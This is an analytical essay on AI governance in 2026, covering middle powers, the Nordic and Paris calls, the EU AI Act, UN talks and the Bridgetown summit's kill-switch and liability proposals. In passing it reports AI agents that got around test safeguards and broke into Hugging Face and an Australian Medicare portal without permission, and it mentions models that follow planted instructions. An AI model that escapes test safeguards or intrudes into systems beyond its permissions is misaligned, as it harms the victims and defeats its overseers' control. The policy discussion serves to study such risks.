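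Both results are dated because Chinese developers have replaced those models several times. The developers may have improved the safeguards, but outsiders have little evidence of this without published safety frameworks from the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments.

Chinese regulators test models before companies offer them to the public in China. Their 2023 rules on generative AI focus heavily on content, including political content, and exempt services that are not available to people in mainland China. Some effects still reach users abroad. A model that learned to refuse violent requests in Chinese may refuse some of them in English too. It may also repeat official positions on Chinese politics, as CAISI found DeepSeek's models did.

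One safety advantage of an open-weight model over any hosted model is that local researchers can correct its faults without asking the developer, by training it further on examples in their own language. The developers of the two Kazakh-language models could do this with Meta's weights. For accuracy in languages such as Chichewa, this may matter more than the difference in refusals, provided that someone has the skill and money to do the work.

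### Can middle powers keep a choice?

Countries already combine technology from both sides. Business Standard describes a platform from Humain, a Saudi AI company, that uses an open Chinese model, and Saudi Arabia also buys Nvidia's chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies says Japan, an American ally, is unlikely to reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Mari Pangestu, a senior Indonesian economic official, wants her country to be "part of both".

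Brookings argues that middle powers can protect this freedom by acting together, even though none can match the United States or China alone. The argument is strongest for threats of exclusion. If only Singapore joined the Shanghai organisation, Washington could exclude it and lose little. If Singapore, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all joined, Washington would have to choose between enforcing its rule and keeping a leading chipmaking country and several large hosts of data centres.

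But each of these governments would do better if the others defied Washington while it stayed loyal and received the chips. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. By signing the Pax Silica declaration, the countries with the most leverage over the supply chain agreed to coordinate enforcement of their technology controls with the United States, so they may use that leverage on Washington's behalf. No group of members has publicly refused the American demand.

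Cooperation is more promising where no country has to defy a superpower. Several countries could test leading American, Chinese and French open models in their own languages and share the results, or keep one tested model ready for all of them to use during a cutoff. They also have a supplier outside both camps in Mistral, whose newest model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones, according to Business Standard. A country such as Malawi could use published results and open weights without joining the group, but not chips that a few middle powers had bought for themselves.

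On paper, countries have less room to avoid choosing a side. In December 2025 the United States called Pax Silica a partnership that isolated nobody, but eight months later it was drafting letters about exclusion. In November, American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries added pressure on data-centre hosts. Only one member is confirmed to belong to both groupings. An unnamed person familiar with the American position told reporters that this shows most Pax Silica members declined to support China's initiative. But most of those members are American allies and might have stayed out of a Chinese organisation without any letter.

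AI Central argues that a country can join both without formal contradiction, because Pax Silica covers the physical supply chain and WAICO covers governance and capacity building. The declaration's references to frontier models blur that division, and Washington has rejected it in any case. In practice, the limit depends on how the State Department applies "substantively". Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, says it is considering WAICO membership. Washington would find Singapore much harder to expel than Kazakhstan, so Singapore's decision and the American response would show more clearly than the texts how much choice countries have left.

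## The Nordic and Paris calls for control of frontier AI

Singapore and Kazakhstan, both members of Pax Silica, also joined an initiative that neither Washington nor Beijing leads. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland, together with 18 other countries and the European Commission, called for stricter control of frontier models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed on 9 November with a declaration that AI companies also signed. Both texts rely on goodwill. Some politicians and scholars want to go further and keep untested models off their countries' markets.

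### The Nordic call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It appeared two days after the office of Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese, one of the signatories, learned of the Medicare breach.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states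 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The signatories did not promise to pass laws requiring companies to test their models. Only governments can impose that requirement, and without it testing is voluntary. The signatories also set no dates and did not say where the capability thresholds should lie.

The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This promise appears in the introduction, but none of the demands would fulfil it. The demand on governments would widen access to expertise and testing, but not to the models themselves. Malawi could use it to ask for help with a test in Chichewa, but not to complain if an American order switched off its nurses' service again.

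Only eight of the European Union's 27 members were among the first signatories. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries, and no Latin American or South Asian government signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries instead of 20, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc also notes the absence of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Chatham House notes that the group includes both democracies and non-democracies, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It considers the statement only a call to action, but thinks it may be a sign that middle powers are building the networks they need.

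Norwegian prime minister Støre and Finnish president Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October. According to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, Støre said there was a consensus that governments cannot ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested states are now to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania was not among the first signatories, but its foreign minister attended and offered the country's expertise to thematic groups. By 20 November, 32 states reportedly supported the call.

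### The Paris Call

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, many of them by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). All of them except France had already signed the Nordic call. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone took part without signing.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion.

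Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models that builds on the work of the network of safety institutes. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the tests will focus on cyberattacks, loss of human control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better warnings about serious incidents.

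Developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. They also promised to strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to shut a model down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

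A public repository of test results could help a user country most. If it names the models, which the network's ten-language exercise did not, a hospital in Mombasa could see how well each one resists misuse. The hospital would still learn little about whether a model recommends wrong doses, because the planned tests concentrate on attacks and loss of control.

The shutdown promise is harder to apply to signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish open weights and cannot switch off downloaded copies. Shutting down a hosted model cuts off every clinic that depends on it, so a ministry would want warning and a tested fallback.

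The French presidency's description of the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response is generous, because 16 companies, including five of the ten that signed in Paris, had made a joint pledge at Seoul in 2024. The Seoul pledge was also stricter in some ways. It included risk thresholds and a promise to withhold unsafe models, whereas Stanciuc found no shared risk limits in the Paris text.

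The French communiqué also sets no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews (2026) reported. The missing timetable matters because the deadline in the Seoul pledge seems to have worked. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks any means of enforcement.

### Making sales depend on tests

A market-access condition is a rule that a system may be sold in a territory only if it meets stated requirements. Macron came close to proposing one for AI in mid-November, when he said that AI should be audited and certified in advance, much as toys are, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. A toy cannot legally be sold in the European Union without a mark declaring that it meets safety rules, wherever it was made.

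The comparison with toys is loose because manufacturers can declare most toys safe themselves if they follow European standards, and an outside body must examine only the rest. An independent audit of every frontier model would be stricter than the rules for toys.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr make the proposal more directly in an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers to combine their markets and admit only models that have passed mandatory pre-release tests and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants. They also suggest shared testing facilities and a common agenda in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

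The coalition would first have to decide which models the rule covers, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by measured hacking ability. It would then approve testers and agree that a pass in one member country counts in all of them. A developer would submit its model for testing, fix any serious faults and receive a certificate. If it sold the model without a certificate, members could fine its local subsidiary and forbid their hospitals, banks and cloud companies to buy from it.

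This works best for hosted models because their customers need accounts and pay bills, but anyone can copy an open-weight model from a server abroad. The coalition could still stop a hospital in Madrid from using an uncertified copy, but it could not stop a determined hacker there from doing so.

### Three choices for a developer

Suppose a Californian developer expects a new hosted model to earn $1.2 billion in profit, spread evenly over its first year. Of this, $720 million would come from the United States, $360 million from a coalition of 30 countries, and $120 million from the rest of the world, including Malawi. The coalition requires an independent test that costs $40 million and takes a month. The developer could also maintain a separate version for the coalition, with its own staff, filters and updates, for $90 million a year.

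If the developer releases one tested model everywhere, it loses a month's worldwide profit, $100 million, and pays for the test. If it keeps a separate version for the coalition, it loses a month's profit from the coalition, $30 million, and pays for both the test and the second version. If it withdraws from the coalition's market, it loses all $360 million of its profit there.

| Developer's choice | Cost to the developer | Coalition countries | Malawi |
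|---|---|---|---|
| One tested model for all markets | $140 million | Tested model after a month | The same tested model after a month |
| Separate version for the coalition | $160 million | Tested model after a month | Untested model at once |
| Withdrawal from the coalition | $360 million | No new model | Untested model at once |

With these figures, the developer would choose one tested model, but it would keep two versions if the second cost less than $70 million a year. The coalition's size matters even more. If its members accounted for less than $140 million of the profit, withdrawing would be cheapest. Norway and Finland alone might account for $12 million, so the developer would leave.

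How much Malawi gains from a single tested model depends on what the testers check. Suppose the nurses ask 4,000 questions a day, and the old model gets 6% of them wrong while the untested new one gets 4% wrong. If the test covers health questions in Chichewa and the repairs cut the error rate to 3%, the nurses would get about 47,400 wrong answers over the year, including those from the old model during the month of waiting. They would get 58,400 if they used the untested model from the first day.

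If the test covers only weapons and cyberattacks, the error rate stays at 4%, and the nurses would get 2,400 more wrong answers because of the delay than if the coalition had never existed. But everyone in Malawi would be better protected from people who misuse the model. It is hard to say which matters more without knowing how dangerous the untested model is.

A separate version is the worst outcome for Malawi's safety because the country never receives the repairs. It also protects coalition members less than they might hope. Patients in Madrid would get a better model, but a criminal elsewhere could use the unrepaired version to attack a Spanish hospital. The coalition could prevent this by requiring developers to sell the same tested version in every country they serve, though that would make withdrawal more likely.

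Withdrawal could also affect countries outside the coalition. If the Malawian ministry bought its service from a company in Nairobi and Kenya had joined the coalition, neither the company nor the nurses could use the new model.

### What the EU AI Act shows

The European Union is the best place to look for evidence, because its AI Act already sets conditions for selling general-purpose models there, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and ask a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers that do not comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

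This is weaker than the certificate Macron has in mind. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model, so the checks may come after millions of people have started using it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also targets risks with a significant impact on the European market, so it does not require anyone to check whether a model gives the right dose in Chichewa.

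According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright a few weeks after a series of incidents at several laboratories. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not say which companies received the demands. The demands were the Commission's first known step, and a modest one. They do not fix any model by themselves, though the companies' answers may lead to changes.

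There is little public evidence that the Act has changed models worldwide. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which is a change in how the company deals with Brussels. Several developers have also signed the EU's code of practice and follow written safety frameworks, which should affect models before they are released in any country. But many of these frameworks date from the Seoul pledge, and California now requires them as well, so we cannot tell how much the Act added.

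When European rules have been stricter than those elsewhere, companies have sometimes adopted the European standard everywhere, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect." Whether they do depends partly on the cost of making two versions. Apple gave the iPhone a standard charging port worldwide in 2023, ahead of a European deadline, because a second design would have complicated manufacturing. When another European law required it to allow rival app stores the next year, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, since software is easy to vary by country.

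AI models fall between the two. Training a second frontier model would be extremely expensive, so protection built into the model is likely to spread to other regions. A filter that checks questions and answers is much cheaper to switch on in one region and off in another.

Facebook's response to the EU's data protection law is a discouraging precedent for African countries. The company's users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had contracts with its Irish subsidiary, so the law might have protected them. Shortly before the law took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion of these users to contracts with its American company.

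Several AI products have also reached Europe late. Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023, but in the EU only in July. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived more than two months after its American release, Apple's AI features about five months after theirs, and Meta's assistant about a year and a half after its own. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that process images.

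Most of these delays had more to do with data protection and competition law, or uncertainty about them, than with the AI Act. All of them began before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The US order in June caused the most important gap in Europe's access in 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency then waited until September for Mythos 5.

The record therefore gives some support to each outcome in the example. Developers have accepted considerable trouble to sell in Europe, and in every case above except Meta's licences the product eventually arrived. But even the EU's large market did not prevent delays or separate versions, and a coalition without the EU would have much less to offer.

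### Whether middle powers have enough leverage

The economies that LaForge and Orr name together produced roughly as much as the United States in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. But economic output overstates how strong the threat of exclusion is, because companies care about what customers spend on AI, and that spending is much more concentrated in the United States.

Shortages of computing power weaken the threat further. When demand exceeds supply, a developer that leaves a market can sell that computing time elsewhere. If the developer in the example above could earn back two-thirds of its profit from the coalition this way, withdrawal would cost it only $120 million, less than testing, and it would leave.

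The coalition would also hurt itself by carrying out the threat. If Spanish companies had rebuilt their software around an American model, a ban on its successor would leave them with an older tool while competitors in Texas used the new one. A developer that knows this may ignore the threat, which illustrates Gideon Rachman's warning in The Straits Times about dangerously dependent smaller nations.

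Macron's reply is to build an alternative. *Инвестиции от 50 млрд. евро и контрол върху изкуствения интелект в Европа* (Груев, 2026) summarises a statement in which he called for one gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028 so that Mistral can keep up. He put the cost at about €50 billion over five years, from public and private sources, and wants part of Europe's capacity reserved for European companies. *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML then agreed in early December to develop computing capacity in Europe. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen justified such investment by pointing out that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

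A good European model would make it easier to turn away an American one, but €10 billion a year is only about a sixtieth of what the Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. The plan also gives developers abroad a reason to suspect that certification is meant to protect Mistral. The coalition could address this suspicion by applying the same tests to every model and letting testers from several countries run them. A stronger Mistral would give Malawi a useful third supplier, but Malawi could not run its nurses' service on capacity reserved for European companies.

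The threat does not have to be very large to work if the condition is easy to meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already promised in Paris to let independent experts evaluate their models. A law requiring this would be a small burden for them and would mainly affect companies that did not sign, such as Google and Meta. This seems the best argument for starting with a narrow test, although such a test would probably leave out accuracy in African languages.

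### American retaliation

The US government has treated foreign rules for American technology companies as a trade dispute before. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That December, less than two weeks after the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X, the US Trade Representative's office named Mistral among European firms that could face fees or restrictions.

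Washington could also make the condition impossible to meet. It has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic once to keep new models from British testers. If an American order forbade a developer to share its model with foreign testers while a European law required it, the developer could obey both only by staying out of Europe. The coalition's members would then lose access because of their own law, even if Washington never announced a ban.

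Governments could reduce this risk by accepting American test results where they cover the same dangers and testing only for what the Americans had not checked. They could also let American officials see a model first, though this would mean a longer wait. Applying the rule equally to Chinese and European models would weaken accusations of discrimination but might not stop them.

Acting together also makes retaliation more expensive, since a tariff on 30 countries would hurt American importers more than a tariff on one. But the American government can target members individually. It might, for example, offer Singapore faster chip deliveries to leave and threaten South Africa with higher tariffs if it stayed. A coalition whose members depend on Washington for chips, and often for defence, would be hard to hold together.

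### Members with different aims

Most of the countries that would give a coalition its influence have joined neither call. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the Nordic call, and the only signatories from LaForge and Orr's list were South Africa and eight EU members. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the Paris meeting and supported closer technical exchanges, but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, prefers to pursue international standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

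Even the EU's governments disagree about priorities. EU leaders held their first discussion devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November, and their ministers met in Brussels on 1 December. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Hungary's minister wanted the EU to start work on an international agreement, and his government had proposed placing outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. Estonia's minister was concerned about propaganda and autonomous weapons. Poland's minister wanted more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks. Germany's minister said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models.

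These aims can compete for the same money and officials. Germany has reason to avoid rules that would slow its companies, and a government that hopes to host an American data centre will not want to offend the investors. Countries outside a coalition also get much of the benefit if developers sell the same tested model everywhere, so each government has a reason to let others take the risk.

The EU could still start alone, because it already has a law and a large enough market to interest every major developer. Other governments could then recognise its certificates without passing a full AI law or joining a formal bloc. Kenya, for instance, could accept European test results on hacking and weapons, and ask for its own tests only on health questions in Kiswahili.

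## The United Nations dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

The United Nations' talks on AI have been open to all 193 member states from the start, whereas the Nordic and Paris texts began with small groups of governments and gained signatories later. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. On 23 November, the UN and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, who leads Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people, said at the summit that buyers of AI need an off switch and that developers should pay for damage their agents cause.

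### The dialogue and the scientific panel

In September 2024 an advisory body to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, recommended that the United Nations create a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund and a network for building skills. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, but not the fund.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its mandate, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, is to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions on governance. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules or order a company to test a model. Its second session will be in New York in 2027.

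The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, drawn from every region, who do not represent a government or an employer. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The panel assesses existing research and reports to the Dialogue each year. The International AI Safety Report does similar work but depends heavily on the British government, whereas the General Assembly gave the panel its mandate.

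In Geneva, Guterres repeated the panel's warning that AI systems act with less and less human oversight. His most specific request, set out in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, was for a child safety pledge. Companies would test any system that children can access for dangers specific to children, accept independent oversight, block sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to a person. Children in Malawi would benefit if the large developers did this in every country, but Guterres named no company that had agreed.

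The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a more ambitious roadmap, with a common framework for testing frontier models and agreed thresholds for disclosure. In November Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks on common approaches to testing, so they had evidently not agreed on them in Geneva.

He also said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica (2026). This is doubtful if taken literally, because the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one American and one Chinese. He probably meant smaller forums. His advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, which is close to his number. For most of these governments, Geneva was probably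 the first meeting on AI rules where they could speak for themselves.

### What the hosts proposed in Bridgetown

The UN expected ministers, company executives, heads of safety institutes and members of the scientific panel to attend, and planned no negotiated outcome. The hosts closed the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The Berliner Zeitung describes the text as a political appeal without firm financial commitments.

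The main proposal is a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot apply all this alone. It would also require cross-border reporting of serious incidents. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Each country would use the framework to build its own safety system.

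In 2023 the American standards agency NIST published a voluntary guide with almost the same name that gives an idea of how such a framework works. An organisation decides who is responsible for an AI system, lists what could go wrong, and measures how likely and how serious each problem is. It then fixes the problem, accepts it or stops using the system. Malawi's health ministry could follow these steps for the risk of wrong doses in Chichewa. With a UN version, officials in Lilongwe and Nairobi would use the same terms and comparable tests, so Malawi could rely on a Kenyan result if the two services were similar enough.

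Accounts of the timetable differ slightly. UN News reported that Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions", whereas AFP, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, quoted him asking them to develop the framework within the next year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and plans to recommend the subject to his successor. It is also undecided who would provide the independent oversight.

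Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Several governments could pay for a data centre, or rent part of one, and share the computing time among their ministries and universities. The Malawian health ministry could keep a tested open-weight model there to use in a cutoff like the one in June.

The one rough estimate we have of the need comes from a speaker cited in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, who said that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to 5% of that. Even the full 2.5 million hours is surprisingly little for a continent. It would keep about 35 servers with eight chips each running all year, whereas Kazakhstan plans a single site with 100,000 processors. The estimate probably covers only people who already have a project and lack the hardware.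 If so, a first pool could be quite cheap. Renting capacity would avoid the underused "white elephant" data centres that another speaker warned about, but the host country could favour its own users in a shortage, and new chips might need an American export licence.

Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI in New Delhi in February 2026, with a target of $3 billion for skills, data and computing power. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*, he described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The Bridgetown declaration seeks about the same amount in initial pledges but names no donors. Divided equally among some 130 developing countries, $3 billion would be about $23 million each. That could not pay for frontier models, but it could pay for people who test models and deal with failures. This would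 fit the aim, set out in a United Nations report on capacity building, of having a minimum capacity in countries in different regions.

The network is further along, with 27 centres in five regions by the time of the summit, according to WAM (2026), up from more than 20 in July. Governments nominate the centres, and the network is meant to share knowledge and widen access to training. Because it builds on existing initiatives, the number of centres is not a measure of new staff or courses.

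| Body or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Existing, with one session so far | Runs within the UN system |
| Scientific panel | Existing, with 40 members | Runs within the UN system |
| Network of 27 centres | Existing | UN support, but no sum announced in Bridgetown |
| Risk management framework | Only proposed | None announced |
| Regional GPU pools | Only proposed | None announced |
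| Capacity fund | Only proposed | Target of about $3 billion, no donors named |

### An off switch as a condition of purchase

In a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency. She wanted this power to be "a condition of the sale". The switch would let a buyer stop a system that its supplier would keep running, but it would not have kept Fable 5 working in Bridgetown during the American order in June.

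A ministry can stop a service that only answers questions by no longer sending it questions, but an agent is harder to stop. Suppose an agent that updates patients' records in Malawi starts entering wrong doses at two in the morning, after a new version arrives. It has passwords to the records system and several hundred tasks under way.

The contract would have to let a named official suspend the service at once, without proving a breach or paying a penalty. The supplier would have to end the running tasks, cancel the agent's access and confirm this within minutes. The ministry would also need its data in a usable format and logs of every record the agent had changed. The same duties would have to bind any reseller or cloud company between the ministry and the developer. The ministry would be safer still if it issued the agent's passwords itself, because it could then cancel them even if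 it couldn't reach the supplier.

Governments could put such terms into a standard contract. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, recommends common purchasing guidelines that require transparency, auditability, data portability and interoperability. The auditability requirement would help with the logs and the portability requirement would help with the data, but buyers would still need an explicit right to suspend the service.

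A purchase contract covers only what the government buys. Banks and private citizens have their own accounts, so Barbados would need a law to cut those off. The law would have to require providers to block Barbadian accounts when ordered, and state who can give the order, what counts as an emergency, and how soon a court must review the decision. Without firm limits, a government could use this power against a service that its critics rely on, much as some governments shut down the internet around elections.

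The switch would not stop an agent that enters Barbadian computers from abroad, as OpenAI's agent did with Australian ones, or a downloaded open-weight model running on someone's own machine. It could stop a faulty agent that a ministry had bought, a problem that may become common as more ministries use agents.

Barbados is a small customer, but suppliers would lose little by accepting the clause, since they can already suspend accounts. The burden would be larger for the buyer, which needs a fallback ready before it can safely use the switch. Caribbean governments could ask for the clause together. Andrew Wheatley, a Jamaican minister, said in September that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, has more influence than 15 separate ones, according to Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026).

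### Payment for damage by an agent

Mottley also agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. If the bank had bought the agent, its contract could specify who pays. If the agent came from a test in California, the bank would have no contract with the developer and would have to rely on the general law of damages.

Suppose the intrusion costs the bank $600,000 in repairs and lost business. In an ordinary negligence case, the bank would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss, but the developer holds most of the records that could prove it. A Barbadian court would also have to accept authority over a company with no office in the country. If the bank won, it might then need to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The legal fees could approach the $600,000, so many banks would accept a small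 settlement or give up.

A law could make this easier by imposing strict liability, under which the developer pays for damage its agent causes even if the developer was careful. The bank would then have to prove only that the agent caused the damage and how much the damage cost. The law could also require developers to keep logs, show them to victims and carry insurance. Barbados could pass such a law, but it could not oblige a Californian court to enforce a judgment based on it.

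Governments solved a similar problem for oil tankers. Under a 1992 convention, a tanker's owner is liable for pollution up to a limit, even without proof of fault, and owners of larger tankers must carry insurance. Victims sue in the country where the damage happened, and the other member states recognise the judgment. A separate fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, covers part of the damage above the limit. The United States never joined and has its own law.

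The tanker liability system works without the United States because member countries can turn away uninsured tankers at their ports. AI agents don't have to pass through a port, and most developers' money is in the United States or China. A treaty on damage caused by AI would therefore need the United States or China as a member, or members where developers do enough business for compensation to be collected locally.

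Strict liability also has drawbacks. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk may charge a great deal or refuse to cover it, and a developer may avoid small markets, although its agents could still cause accidents there. The bank may share the blame if it ignored a known flaw for months.

Companies have accepted the general idea of responsibility. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace to an audience that included executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The principles state that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Deployers are the organisations that put a system to use. The principles are voluntary and were not designed to shape regulation.

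The sentence gives the bank some support, but it also lets the developer argue that the bank should have repaired the flaw or that nobody could have foreseen the hack. The second argument has become harder to believe since agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The Paris signatories' promise of clearer rules on cross-border damage could help more than the Dumfries principles if governments turn it into law.

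### Incident response in rich and poor countries

When a warning arrives, an incident response team checks whether an attacker got in, fixes the vulnerability and restores the service. Gill said before the summit, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes more than 80 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so rich countries average about six teams each, while poor countries have about one team for every four countries. The count probably misses some informal groups and does not measure skill, but adjusting for both would not close a gap this large.

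Suppose a developer warns two health ministries at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its agent has found a flaw in a widely used hospital system. Suppose also that attackers learn of the flaw at the same time and need ten hours to use it, as the Australian home affairs minister estimated. The first ministry has a team on duty, which repairs the system by midnight, before the attackers can get in. The second ministry's only technician reads the email at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours after it arrived, when the attackers have had 52 hours in the system.

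Test results are also less useful to governments without technical staff. A published report that a model follows planted instructions helps a ministry whose staff can check whether its own agent reads outside emails. A ministry without such staff may not know which model its supplier uses. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all.

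Repairs to a hosted model avoid this weakness because the clinic gets them without doing anything. An incident-reporting system could even make countries without teams less safe if it publicized flaws sooner.

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five full-time staff. Ten countries with a desk each would need 50 people, but a shared desk with two people on duty would need only ten. If a full national team cost $1 million a year, a team in each of 25 low-income countries would cost $250 million over ten years, a twelfth of the fund that Guterres wants. Response teams would be a better first use of the money than chips, because they also help against criminals who use no AI.

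### The United States, China and developing countries

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*. In September Donald Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Before the Bridgetown summit, the UN expected Washington to send a senior diplomat, so the Americans had not refused to attend. They seem willing to listen at the UN, but prefer to deal with their own companies and directly with China.

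China has taken a friendlier position. It was among the first countries to nominate a centre for the UN network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), and Chinese experts were due to attend the summit. The network requires little of Beijing and fits with the AI aid it already gives. Agreeing to independent evaluation of advanced models would be a greater concession, because it would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as to OpenAI. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either Washington or Beijing.

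Guterres has acknowledged that the UN cannot do this without the countries that have the most advanced AI. In September he said that those countries should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. In Bridgetown he added that the countries most exposed to AI risks should help make the decisions instead of just adapting to them, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). Both proposals are reasonable, but the incident channel that the United States and China announced a week after his September remarks does not include the exposed countries.

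Developing countries want different things from the UN talks. Costa Rica's delegate asked for modest technical steps before the 2027 session, according to a United Nations transcript of the Geneva Dialogue. These steps include shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and test methods in several languages, and could lead countries to recognise each other's tests. Wheatley wants AI systems to represent Caribbean languages and dialects. Mottley warned that "the horse has already bolted" and wants governments to legislate.

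Many of these governments also want AI sooner. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it had to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from faster adoption there, but health ministries that are short of doctors may still agree with him.

### Broad membership and weak commitments

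Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. But the advisory body's proposals have advanced mainly where they cost governments little. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue within a year of the recommendation, and the network has its centres, but the fund has no named donors after more than two years.

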